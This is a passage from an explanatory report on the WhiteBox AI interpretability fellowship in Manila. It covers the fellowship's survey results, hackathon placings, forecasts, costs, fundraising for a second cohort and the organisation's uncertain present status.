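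The three missing answers matter more, because if each of those fellows had answered 5, the average for the whole cohort would have been about 8.5, the organisers' target for both cohorts. Ten fellows answered the survey, and ten went on to the research phase. If they were the same ten, nobody who left after the training answered the survey.

Scores this high may also do little to distinguish one programme from another. Pivotal Research (2024), which runs a research fellowship, reported almost identical figures of 9.33 out of 10 and +88 for its 15 fellows that year.

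The survey result closest to WhiteBox's purpose was a rise in the average fellow's interest in becoming an interpretability or safety researcher, from "neutral" before the Trials to "interested" afterwards. "Interested" meant that the career was one of their top three plans, though not necessarily the first. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the training. The fellows had chosen to apply, AI was constantly in the news, and they may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

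What participants do after a programme is better evidence. MATS surveyed and interviewed the 36 researchers in its spring 2024 extension phase about five months after the phase ended, and found that 75% had published results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS takes much more advanced people, so 75% would be an unfair target for WhiteBox, but asking whether participants have published results would suit beginners too.

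### Two hackathons in May 2024

The fellow Ivan Enclonar, Kyle Reynoso of WhiteBox's staff and Lexley Villasis won first place and $1,000 in the AI and Democracy Hackathon, one of Apart Research's weekend competitions. It ran from 3 to 6 May and drew 23 final entries. Their project, *Beyond Refusal*, examined how robust open models are after training meant to make them forget hazardous information.

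Three weeks later, four other fellows, advised by Reynoso, won third place and $300 in Apart's AI Security Evaluation Hackathon, according to WhiteBox Research. Their entry, *Say No to Mass Destruction*, benchmarked how reliably language models refuse to answer dangerous questions.

The third-place finish is better evidence about the training than the win, although the win was more impressive. Only one of the three winners was a fellow, and another was a working machine learning engineer who taught on the programme. In the second hackathon, everyone on the team was a fellow who had finished the Trials two weeks earlier. A staff member helped them, and some had arrived with strong competition records, so selection explains part of the result. It was still a good result for a group that included people who had only recently learned the basics.

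It also nearly met the first target from 2023, which was at least third place in an interpretability hackathon. The founders had said they would accept another credible competition if the interpretability hackathons did not run on schedule. Neither of the May events was specifically about interpretability, and the third-placed project tested models' answers rather than their internal workings.

Probably in October or November, Apart invited all five fellows who had placed to join Apart Lab, its follow-on research programme. The invitations were a real opportunity, but they followed from the placings and so add little independent evidence of ability. Two fellows were also interning on an Apart project, so most of the outside recognition came from one organisation. Apart later appealed for money on Manifund to keep going, and Tan urged more funders to help, calling Apart's competitions a great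 way into AI safety research.

### Forecasts for the rest of 2024

In July 2024 the organisers published three goals for the first cohort, with a probability for each. They made their forecasts individually and combined them by "linear opinion pooling with equal weights", which means taking the ordinary average:

*pooled forecast = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ÷ 3*

If the three people had said 40%, 50% and 72%, for instance, the pooled forecast would be 54%. Averaging stops one very optimistic colleague from determining the forecast, but it cannot correct for optimism that all three share, and they were forecasting the success of their own programme.

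| Goal | Deadline | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve or substantially advance at least four open problems | End of September 2024 | 54% | Unestablished |
| At least one fellow wins a place in an outside programme, role or grant, at least half-time | End of 2024 | 75% | Five invitations to Apart Lab; a half-time place is unconfirmed |
| At least four fellows spend 10 hours a week on interpretability projects or alignment study | End of 2024 | 79% | Unestablished |

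The first goal was ambitious. "Substantial progress" meant a paper, post or demonstration at least as rigorous as the "an" neuron post, and only six fellows were working on the listed problems, each of them alone. Suppose that each fellow tackled one problem and had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The probability that at least four of the six succeed is

*15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶*

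which comes to 54% when *p* is 60%. So the forecast amounts to saying that a typical fellow, new to the field and working part-time, would more likely than not match a well-regarded piece of research within four months.

For comparison, Manifold's prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) counted how many of Nanda's problems had any work listed against them, whether or not that work solved them. The count was 12 in July 2023 and about 28 at the start of 2025, when the market resolved at 14%. The whole field had therefore listed work on about 16 more problems in a year and a half. Some people never register their work, so the true number is probably higher, but four from WhiteBox by September would have been a substantial share.

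In the spring, Tan described the second goal as a place in a full-time research fellowship such as MATS. By July the goal was easier to meet, because a half-time place was enough and both Apart Lab and SPAR, another research programme, counted. The organisers first put the chance of meeting it at 52%, then raised their estimate to 75% after the Apart invitations arrived.

They also required the acceptance to be "counterfactual", meaning that the fellow would not have got in without WhiteBox. This is a good requirement, but it is very hard to check. An informatics olympiad medallist who joins a research programme might have found it without WhiteBox, while someone who first heard of interpretability at the Manila salon probably would not have.

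WhiteBox opened a public prediction market on Manifold for each goal, but it is unclear how those markets resolved. In his final reports on Manifund, Tan accounted for the spending and linked to a separate retrospective on the cohort, but did not give the cohort's results. It is therefore unclear how many of the ten fellows finished the research phase (the target was seven), how many open problems they solved, whether anyone took up an Apart Lab place at least half-time or got into MATS, and how many were still working 10 hours a week at the end of the year.

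Even with those answers, the forecasts would be hard to score, because they all assumed full funding for the second cohort and WhiteBox received only the lower of the two amounts it had asked for. Strictly, the forecasts therefore no longer apply, although the size of a grant in September can hardly have affected research that ended in August.

The organisers set a second group of goals for January to May 2025, covering fellows from either cohort. They gave a 55% chance of eight more open problems, 65% of two more outside places and 89% of four more people working 10 hours a week. Each forecast assumed that the matching 2024 goal had been met, so the chance of meeting both goals is roughly the product of the two forecasts, or about 30% for the open problems, 49% for the outside places and 70% for continued work.

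### What the first cohort cost

WhiteBox asked for $73,460 in 2023 and eventually received $84,000 for the first cohort. Araujo gave $12,000 through Manifund, and four smaller donations brought the total there to $12,420. In November the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety work, approved $61,460, the original request minus Araujo's contribution. The same fund later added a second grant of $10,120.

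The grants work out to about $6,460 for each of the 13 people admitted, or $8,400 for each of the ten who entered the research phase. These figures overstate the fellowship's cost because the grants also paid for other work. The 2023 plan reserved only about 70% of staff time for finding and training people, so the second row of the table counts 70% of the total. This slightly understates the cost, because some of the money paid for things only the fellowship needed, such as food and rooms.

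| Share of the money | Total | Per person admitted | Per person entering research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $84,000 | $6,460 | $8,400 |
| 70% | $58,800 | $4,520 | $5,880 |

Most of the money probably went on salaries. In its accounts for the first Manifund grant, WhiteBox Research listed $8,836.55 for staff pay, or 71% of the grant, and $3,583.45 for operations, including the welcoming retreat, room rental and food. The honoraria were a small part of the budget and would have cost about $1,780 if all ten remaining fellows had finished.

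A funder would care more about the cost of each additional person who goes on to do safety research, which depends on the missing outcomes. That cost was $84,000 if the fellowship produced one such person, or $28,000 each if it produced three, the number the founders had hoped for in 2023. The founders' own studying may also have value if they went on to teach more people.

### Paying for a second cohort

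The first round of funding was due to run out in July or August 2024. Tan had started raising more that spring, with a target of $92,300. All but $5,100 of this was for a second cohort, which would run from late September 2024 to March 2025.

By July WhiteBox had raised its preferred request to $136,240, with a minimum of $86,400. The larger sum would pay for the equivalent of 3.75 full-time staff for nine months, and the smaller for 2.75 for eight months. Both work out to between $47,000 and $49,000 per full-time employee per year, including operating costs, so the extra $50,000 was mainly for more staff time. Even the minimum would pay for slightly more staff than WhiteBox had at the time.

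Few funders were interested. Meta Charity Funders turned WhiteBox down. The organisers also applied to the Nonlinear Network but heard nothing encouraging. Fourteen donations on Manifund, the largest $575, raised $2,005. Two weeks before the first cohort ended, WhiteBox still had no money for the second.

The Long-Term Future Fund approved a grant in September. Tan gave the amount as $93,200 and said it was enough for the "lower amount" scenario. A grant listing shows $86,400, the minimum WhiteBox had requested. The reason for the difference is unclear, but with either amount WhiteBox had to run the smaller version of its plan. That month, the Manifund donations went towards salaries while staff evaluated the first cohort and prepared for the next.

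The organisers wanted at least 12 people to complete the second cohort's Trials and at least ten to complete its research phase. If ten had finished, Tan's figure would have come to $9,320 per person, so the second cohort would not have been cheaper per person than the first, even though the organisers could reuse their admissions process and much of their teaching material.

Most of the planned changes addressed weaknesses of the first round. The organisers intended to automate the checking of exercises, steer some fellows towards SPAR, and keep helping people with study and applications after the programme ended. They had rented an office until May 2025 where fellows from either cohort could work. This was a sensible use of money, because a beginner who finishes a course in August with nowhere to continue may well drift out of the field before the next application deadline. Urzo and Reynoso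 were also studying interpretability so that they could give better guidance.

The second cohort began. WhiteBox Research wrote the *WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship Primer (Cohort 2)* for it, and Tan later referred to "our progress so far" with the group. The organisers had suggested possible dates of October 2024 to March 2025. The actual dates, the number of people admitted, the number who finished and the changes the organisers made in practice have not been established.

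WhiteBox was also active outside the fellowship that autumn. *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia's Perspective* (2024), an announcement from the Philippine government technology institute DOST-ASTI, named WhiteBox as a supporter of an online discussion planned for 25 October about whether AI safety in Asia should focus on existential risks or on a wider range of harms.

### The regional round and WhiteBox's present status

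WhiteBox planned to start the third round in June 2025 and admit people from across Southeast Asia. In spring 2024 Tan described it as a full-time programme of one to two months. By July WhiteBox was instead considering flying participants to Manila for a bootcamp of two to four weeks. A short bootcamp makes sense for people who live abroad, since few could travel to a Saturday class for half a year, but it leaves out the long research phase.

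The plan depended on more money, because the organisers had left the third round out of their 2024 funding request and the smaller budget covered staff only until April 2025. It is unclear whether the round took place. The Singapore bootcamp that a WhiteBox co-founder advised was planned for the same month and had a similar format, so it may have met some of the same demand.

WhiteBox's present status is also uncertain. Tan now works at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find high-impact careers, and his profile on an effective altruism forum uses the past tense, saying that WhiteBox "aimed" to develop more researchers in Asia.

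The past tense alone does not prove that WhiteBox has closed, since people often use it for a job they have left. On an undated donation page, WhiteBox Research describes itself in the present tense and says it aims to develop researchers in Asia, rather than Southeast Asia as it had said earlier. The page includes a photograph from the first cohort's closing hackathon, so it dates from May 2024 or later, but it could have stayed online after the organisation stopped working.

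WhiteBox would need a new main funder to run the fellowship again. About 92% of the grants and donations described here came from the Long-Term Future Fund. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, that fund no longer accepts applications, and EA Funds has replaced it with the new Transformative AI Fund.
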